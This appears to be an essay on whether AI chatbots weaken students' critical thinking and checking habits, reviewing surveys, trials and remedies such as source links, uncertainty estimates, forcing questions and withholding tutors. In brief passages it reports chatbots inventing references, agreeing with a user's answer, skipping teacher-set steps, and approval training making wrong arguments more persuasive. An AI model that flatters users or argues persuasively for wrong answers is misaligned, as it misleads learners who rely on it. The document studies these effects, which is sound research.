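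Reducing mental effort can be harmless, as when students use a calculator for long division in a physics lesson. Students may also put the effort somewhere else. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Divekar and colleagues found that students showed more awareness of what they didn't know in their questions to ChatGPT than in their Google searches. So AI changes what students think about as well as how much they think, and the harm depends on whether they hand over the part they were supposed to learn.

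Short experiments can't show whether students think less throughout their coursework, so *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. The students rated how much they trusted and used AI, and how much they agreed with statements about three habits: reflecting on their own understanding, wanting to know why things work, and thinking critically.

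| Habit | Difference for each standard deviation of extra AI use |
|---|---|
| Reflection | −0.66 standard deviations |
| Need for understanding | −0.21 standard deviations |
| Critical thinking | −0.41 standard deviations |

Students who used AI more reported weaker habits on all three measures, and the link with reflection was strong. Students with more experience of AI, or more years at university, showed the same pattern. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which using AI weakens students' habits and the weaker habits lead them to use it more.

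### Why the survey cannot show a cause

Choudhuri and colleagues used a structural equation model, in which researchers draw arrows from supposed causes to supposed effects and software estimates how strong each link is. The software does not determine which way the arrows should point, and Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that their survey shows associations rather than causes.

The simplest case has just two measures, AI use (U) and reflection (R), both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The slope for predicting one from the other is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Both variances are 1, so:

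slope of R on U = slope of U on R = correlation between U and R

A model in which AI use weakens reflection therefore fits the data exactly as well as one in which unreflective students turn to AI. The second model is quite plausible because a student who enjoys puzzling things out has less reason to ask a chatbot.

Something else could also cause both. Suppose that lack of interest in a course has a correlation of 0.81 with AI use and −0.81 with reflection, and that AI use and reflection don't affect each other at all. The correlation between them would then be:

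0.81 × (−0.81) ≈ −0.66

This is as large as the estimate for reflection. No single cause is likely to be that strong, but boredom, time pressure and a heavy workload combined could be. The revision class described earlier had the same problem, because keen students both attended and passed.

The habits were also self-reported, and a student who relies heavily on AI may feel less thoughtful without having changed. Because each student answered only once, the survey could not detect a cycle. Its results would look the same if these students had been just as unreflective before ChatGPT existed.

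### Following students through a term

Two studies followed students for longer. In *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati (2026) studied 68 students over two runs of a university course on reading and criticising research papers. Students could use AI for weekly assignments if they reported how they used it. They then did the same kind of work without help in three exams.

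| Average exam score | First exam | Second exam | Third exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not used AI | 79.6 | 74.7 | 82.2 |
| Had used AI | 71.2 | 70.6 | 80.5 |

The gap shrank from 8.4 points to 1.8, and only the 8.4-point difference was statistically significant. Of the 23 students who used AI, 16 used it for no more than a third of their work, and these students used it less as the term went on. Park and colleagues conclude that most students appeared to adjust their use to better fit their learning.

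This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Students chose whether to use AI, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with. At first the gap narrowed because the students without AI did worse, and everyone may have improved later as they got used to the exams. Some of the 16 light users may have simply tried AI a few times and lost interest.

The other seven students used AI for at least half of their work and scored 7 to 8 points lower than the light users in every exam. After the first exam, one of them began having AI summarise the papers, and their score fell from 65% to 48% and then 38%. Another used AI for almost everything except writing whole answers, and their score rose from 69% to 79%. With so few students, these are only examples, but they show that not all students correct themselves.

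The course also made problems unusually easy to notice, because the exams tested the same skills as the assignments. A student who had relied on AI could discover a problem within weeks. In the adviser experiments, people likewise adjusted their trust when they could see which answers were right. In courses with one exam at the end, students would find out too late.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, from November 2026, gives a less reassuring picture of a single term. It draws on surveys and four focus groups with 43 software students, who spent a semester building a web application in teams. Some described a spiral much like the one Choudhuri and colleagues proposed, in which code they couldn't understand made them rely on AI even more. They also felt ashamed and cut off from their work, which the researchers think gave them less reason to stop relying on AI.

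Other students in the course regained control during the project. They recognised what they didn't know, learned it, and changed how they worked with AI. They said relaxed deadlines and teaching on how to use AI had helped. So even if heavy use weakens students' judgement, some can recover within months.

These are students' own accounts, and the study had no comparison group. But it shows a weakness of questionnaires, because the researchers could not detect the surrender from the fixed survey questions and found it only when students described the project in their own words.

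### Whether the habits last

None of these studies checked what students did after a long period of AI use had ended. The closest test, described by Cash and colleagues, is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before they got an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool.

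This may be a sign that a trained skill can fade within months. But the study compares two periods, and other things, such as the mix of patients, could have changed between them. Spotting growths also differs from deciding to check a claim.

Cash and colleagues think that lasting damage is more likely to affect particular skills than basic abilities such as attention and working memory. They reason that in decades of research on brain training, practice has improved the trained task and little else, so less practice may not lower basic abilities much. But schooling does seem to raise these abilities modestly, they note, so years of reliance on AI, especially in childhood, could still affect them.

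Checking well takes both the habit of doing it and some knowledge of the subject. AI could weaken the knowledge without weakening the habit. A student who has learned less pharmacology will miss more errors about the drug protamine, however often they look things up. The evidence that some uses of AI reduce learning is therefore indirect evidence that they make students worse at checking, at least in that subject.

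The evidence on whether relying on AI weakens reasoning and checking over time is mostly opinion. Helen Pearson's feature *How to stay smart in the age of AI*, published in Nature in autumn 2026, covers the debate. A Chinese newspaper's account of it, *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* ("Will AI weaken students' critical thinking?"; 张, 2026), reports that findings so far are inconsistent and that there are too few rigorous long-term studies. It also reports that 90% of more than 1,000 university teachers in a US survey expected AI to weaken students' critical thinking. In a global survey of over 8,000 students, about 20% of those who used AI said they now found it harder to solve problems without it. Their ability may have declined, or they may have got used to something more convenient.

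One result is mild evidence against such weakening. A week after studying with AI, students in Contractor and Reyes's study wrote another essay without it, and graders rated their use of evidence 0.35 standard deviations higher than that of the other students. But the AI group had only one session with it, so we can infer little about the effect of using AI every day for years.

No long-term or randomised study appears to have tested whether students who rely on AI check less afterwards. Illingworth and Austin (2026), in *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?*, write that no study has yet shown that AI has a lasting effect on a learner's judgement. Cash and colleagues list AI's effect on people's attitudes towards thinking as an open question.

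### The study that is missing

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether reliance on AI weakens checking over time. They would first measure how often students check claims without being asked, then randomly assign whole classes to different kinds of AI for at least a term. Some classes might get an ordinary chatbot and others a tutor that withholds answers, while the rest would carry on as before. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* recommends a similar study of learning, in which each student gets one type of support throughout and researchers follow them for several months.

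The main measurement should be how often students check claims after they no longer have the AI. They would do ordinary coursework containing a few false statements, and software would record whether they opened another source. They should not be told to look for errors, because the test would then measure whether they can check rather than whether they do so unprompted. Some of the false statements should come from a textbook or a classmate, to show whether students had become less careful in general or only with AI. Others should be about a subject the students knew well, so that researchers would not mistake a lack of knowledge for a lost habit of checking. The researchers would have to correct every false statement at the end.

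The study would need to be large. Suppose that 30% of students normally check a doubtful claim, and that a term with a chatbot cuts this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, with one observation per student, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290 students

Students in the same class tend to behave alike, so assigning whole classes gives less information per student. With classes of 30 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates, the number of students needed rises by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, to about 710 students, or 24 classes, in each group. A project the size of the 19-university trial could easily include that many.

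Keeping the groups different would be harder. Most students can open a chatbot on their phone, so the study would compare more AI use with less, or one kind of AI with another. This would shrink any difference in results, so the study would need even more students to detect it. Researchers would also have to record how much AI each student actually used, which students may not want to share.

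## What gets learners to check and reason

Learners who distrusted everything a chatbot wrote would accept fewer wrong explanations, but they would also reject many correct ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, and a warning makes a student reject a fifth of its answers at random. The student would avoid one wrong answer but lose 19 correct ones. If the warning made the student check those 20 answers instead, the student would lose only time. So a remedy has to get people to check answers or help them tell right ones from wrong ones. Ideally, they would also keep checking after they went back to an ordinary chatbot, but we know little about whether they do, because researchers have nearly always measured what people did with the remedy in place or a few minutes later.

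### Changing what the learner reads

Li and colleagues, who had planted errors in a statistics chatbot, later tested two changes to a chatbot's replies. One made them shorter, and the other made every reply express uncertainty. With shorter replies, learners were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, perhaps because a gap in an argument is easier to see with less text around it. But the claim that protamine binds reversibly contains no such gap. A student has to look it up to check it, and shorter replies did not make learners use other resources more.

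When the chatbot always sounded uncertain, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A hedge that appears on every answer can't help anyone tell the right ones from the wrong ones. In the odds formula used earlier for fluent prose, it multiplies the odds of being right by:

P(hedged | right) / P(hedged | wrong) = 1 / 1 = 1

Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make such signals more credible and keep learners engaged in learning even if they stop using the chatbot.

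An AI could instead show its estimated chance of being right, which varies from answer to answer. One group in the LSAT experiment described earlier saw such estimates, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives the results. When the AI was wrong, people with the estimates got 35.0% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answers. When the AI was right, they did worse, at 55.0% compared with 62.5%. If the AI is right a share r of the time, and these two effects stay the same, the change in accuracy in percentage points is:

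(1 − r) × 7.5 − r × 7.5 = 7.5 × (1 − 2r)

The estimates would therefore help only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. In the experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time, so accuracy fell by 1.5 points. If the AI were right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall by almost 7 points. Each group had only about 20 people, so both effects could be due to chance.

Sources worked better in a much larger experiment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw replies from an invented chatbot, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Adding links to answers without explanations cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2%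 to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%.

Chatbots rarely give bare answers, though. When the reply had an explanation, adding links cut acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. That is about the same rate as for a bare answer with no links, so the links did little more than offset the increase caused by the explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people answered 37.0% of the questions correctly if they opened a link, compared with 24.2% if they did not. They also spent about twice as long on the question when they opened one. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were mostly accurate and relevant, yet people who opened them still gave the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. Some participants also said that just seeing links made an answer more believable,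 which is a problem if a chatbot has invented its references.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). To the question about Brazil, for example, the chatbot answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. Only three of the explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, so the questions may have differed in other ways. They suggest that chatbots could highlight inconsistencies for the user. This may become more necessary, since Wen and colleagues found that training on approval made a model's wrong arguments more consistent.

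In the experiment with entrance exam problems, Palod and colleagues showed one group the AI's arguments both for and against each of its answers. This group accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw the answer alone. No other kind of explanation in the study improved both figures by this much, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this kind really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But each difference amounts to about seven judgements out of nearly 100 and could easily be due to chance. People who saw the AI's reasoning trace also had the same overall accuracy as those who saw arguments for and against (60.4%).

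The arguments seemed to help most when people thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. With the arguments, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 47.4% for similar people who saw only the answer. Among people who said they already knew the solution, accuracy was lower with the arguments (61.5%, compared with 80.0%), though there were few such cases. A well-written objection could lead someone to abandon a correct judgement. Students can ask a chatbot to argue against its answer, but a language model writes those objections too, so students still have to test them against something else.

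The results for these changes are easier to compare as the share of questions or judgements that people got right:

| What researchers added | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Links, to a bare answer | 67.2% → 73.4% | 21.8% → 31.8% |
| Links, to an answer with an explanation | 78.2% → 79.9% | 17.2% → 23.1% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% → 67.7% | 45.8% → 53.1% |
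| The AI's estimated chance of being right | 62.5% → 55.0% | 27.5% → 35.0% |

### Making people think before they accept

Software can include steps that make people stop and think before they accept an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must name another possible diagnosis before settling on one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that in earlier work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, these steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

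Ghosh and colleagues compared several forcing questions in an experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app. Three of the plans had a planted flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and the rest just clicked "Proceed".

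No group did significantly better or worse than the people who just clicked "Proceed", either at catching flaws or at accepting sound work. In the abstract, the researchers report that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance, and people who answered it missed significantly fewer flaws than people who answered the "what if" question. But when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions looked harmful, with the odds of accurate feedback less than half those without a question. The study therefore gives little reason to add such questions to a chatbot.

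Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, although the people who answered it missed the most flaws, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have picked the wrong question.

Teachers could also ask students to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which novice programmers had to set out their reasoning before the AI gave them any code, which kept them engaged and discouraged passive copying. The evidence is mixed on whether answering first protects people from wrong advice. In the trial by Kıyak and colleagues, 186 medical students diagnosed three invented patients and then read an argument for a different diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT. They changed their minds only about 15% of the time. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people also answered first, but most of those who disagreed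 with GPT-5 in their first conversation adopted its answer.

Committing to an answer is therefore not enough. The medical students knew something about the subject and read a single message, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants were mostly guessing and could discuss the question with the AI. We also can't tell whether the medical students should have kept their diagnoses, because Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses.

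A student who tries this should probably write down their answer but not show it to the chatbot, which might just agree with it, as in the study by Bo and colleagues. If the chatbot's answer differs, the student knows what to look up.

### Warning and teaching learners

The simplest remedy is a warning label. Half of the students in Kıyak and colleagues' trial saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% for students who saw no notice. The researchers suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly lower it. That is plausible, but the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the notice's effect runs from roughly half the odds of a change to more than double. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60%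 of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance.

A warning did change behaviour in another trial. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, told some of 252 school students that their maths tutor might make mistakes. Surprisingly, these students asked the tutor for significantly more hints than the others did, although it worked the same way for everyone. Perhaps they wanted more information before trusting it. But another hint from the same tutor is not independent evidence, so the students may have sought more help without verifying anything.

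General advice about using AI well may tell students little they don't already know. When Contractor and Reyes asked undergraduates how AI affects learning, most described both a benefit and a harm, and said the result depends on how students use it. At Leicester, none of the students watched the video on using chatbots well.

More specific teaching could tell learners which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried this with software that found a model's weak spots, described them in words and taught them to users. The lessons improved people's accuracy when an AI helped them classify images, but not when GPT-3.5 helped them answer exam questions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

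One possibility was that the model's errors were too scattered to teach. To find out, the researchers sorted questions into groups by topic and calculated two numbers for each group:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all its errors

error ratio = its wrong answers in the group / its right answers in the group

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them on unit conversions, and gets another 40 unit conversions right. That group's coverage is 20% (20/100) and its error ratio is 0.5 (20/40). Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the group's problems wrong. On 4,900 school maths problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. There were therefore patterns to teach, and the researchers found two other likely reasons for the earlier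 failure.

The software that Mozannar and colleagues used was poor at finding the known patterns in the model's failures, although giving GPT-4o the failed questions and asking what they had in common sometimes came close. Judging the teaching by students' final answers was also misleading, because a student may learn that a model is bad at a certain kind of problem and rightly ignore its answer, but still get the problem wrong. Teaching did help when Stringham and colleagues asked people to predict whether the model would get a question right.

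Teaching students where a model tends to fail becomes less useful as models improve. GPT-4o had only one group of maths problems worth teaching, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A student who learned to watch for that group would have no warning of the other 89%. The student should check the model's answers in that group rather than reject them, because at an error ratio of 0.5 there are two right answers for every wrong one. A new model may fail on different questions, so teachers would have to keep updating what they teach.

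Longer courses don't always keep people from being misled either. In the trial described by NEJM Clinician, every physician had taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet planted errors still lowered the scores of the group that saw them. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course made anyone harder to mislead.

A teacher could use planted errors as an exercise, for example by handing out ten AI explanations, telling the class that three are wrong, and revealing which ones after the students have looked for them. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people lowered their trust in a bad adviser only after they had seen the correct answers, which suggests that revealing the errors matters. But students who know that errors are present will look harder than usual, so doing well in the exercise would not show that they check explanations at home.

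### Tutors that withhold the answer

A tutor can also make students reason by asking questions instead of giving solutions, but this has worked less well than its supporters hoped. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year randomised trial at 18 middle schools, where daily remedial maths sessions included Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, report that Khanmigo raised standardised test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor raises them by about 0.10 with similar use, and human tutoring averages 0.32. The hint-giving tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial also did no better than a textbook and notes.

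Students hardly used Khanmigo for reasoning. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. Students used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The tutor was at the side of the page and responded only when asked, so it couldn't help students who made a mistake and didn't ask.

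Asher and colleagues therefore tested a tutor that stepped in after every mistake. They recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three practice problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, with a 10-foot gap for a gate. The answer is:

2x + 2y − 10 = 500

After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, and a second group also saw a standard explanation. A third group saw both and, if they had made a mistake, an explanation of that mistake written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth group discussed the problem with a tutor running on the same model, which asked questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies. One person in this group started with x + 2y = 500, which left out one side of the yard. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, then whether the gate took up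 the entire side, and the person worked out the right equation.

The tutor led people to the correct equation after 64% of their mistakes. On harder versions of the practice problems, tested straight afterwards, the tutor's group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the groups that read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit. But the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the tutor's group showed no advantage on a related problem it hadn't practised or on one that combined several skills.

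The tutoring took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for the explanations, so the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more practice problems. But people found the tutoring less frustrating and more interesting, which matters if students would otherwise ignore the tutor.

The explanations did not reliably improve test scores compared with showing only the correct equation, but people who received explanations or tutoring felt better prepared for the test and rated the feedback as more effective. For the groups that only read explanations, this looks much like the result of Carpenter's experiment, in which a fluent lecture made students expect to remember more than they did.

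The experiment is good evidence that a tutor can get people to reason for themselves, but it did not test whether they check. The tutor had the correct equation in its instructions, and nobody had to decide whether to believe it. Students used to answering a tutor's questions might start questioning an ordinary chatbot's explanations, or they might expect the tutor to catch every mistake.

AI companies now offer similar tutoring in their own chatbots. ChatGPT's study mode guides students step by step instead of giving quick answers. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* says the feature launched as a set of written instructions to the model, and warns that it can behave inconsistently and make mistakes. Written instructions are a weak safeguard. In more than half of the conversations with the college chatbots that Liu and colleagues studied, the AI skipped a step the teacher had asked for. Students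 can also open an ordinary chat and ask for the answer.

Google tested its tutoring model, LearnLM, in a randomised trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the trial, which compared LearnLM with pre-written hints and human tutors. But human tutors supervised LearnLM's messages, a protection that a student working alone doesn't have.

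OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a set of measures, developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford, for tracking students' learning over time, and a randomised trial to validate them. To find out whether such tools also teach students to check, researchers would have to give the same students an ordinary chatbot afterwards and see what they do when it is wrong.
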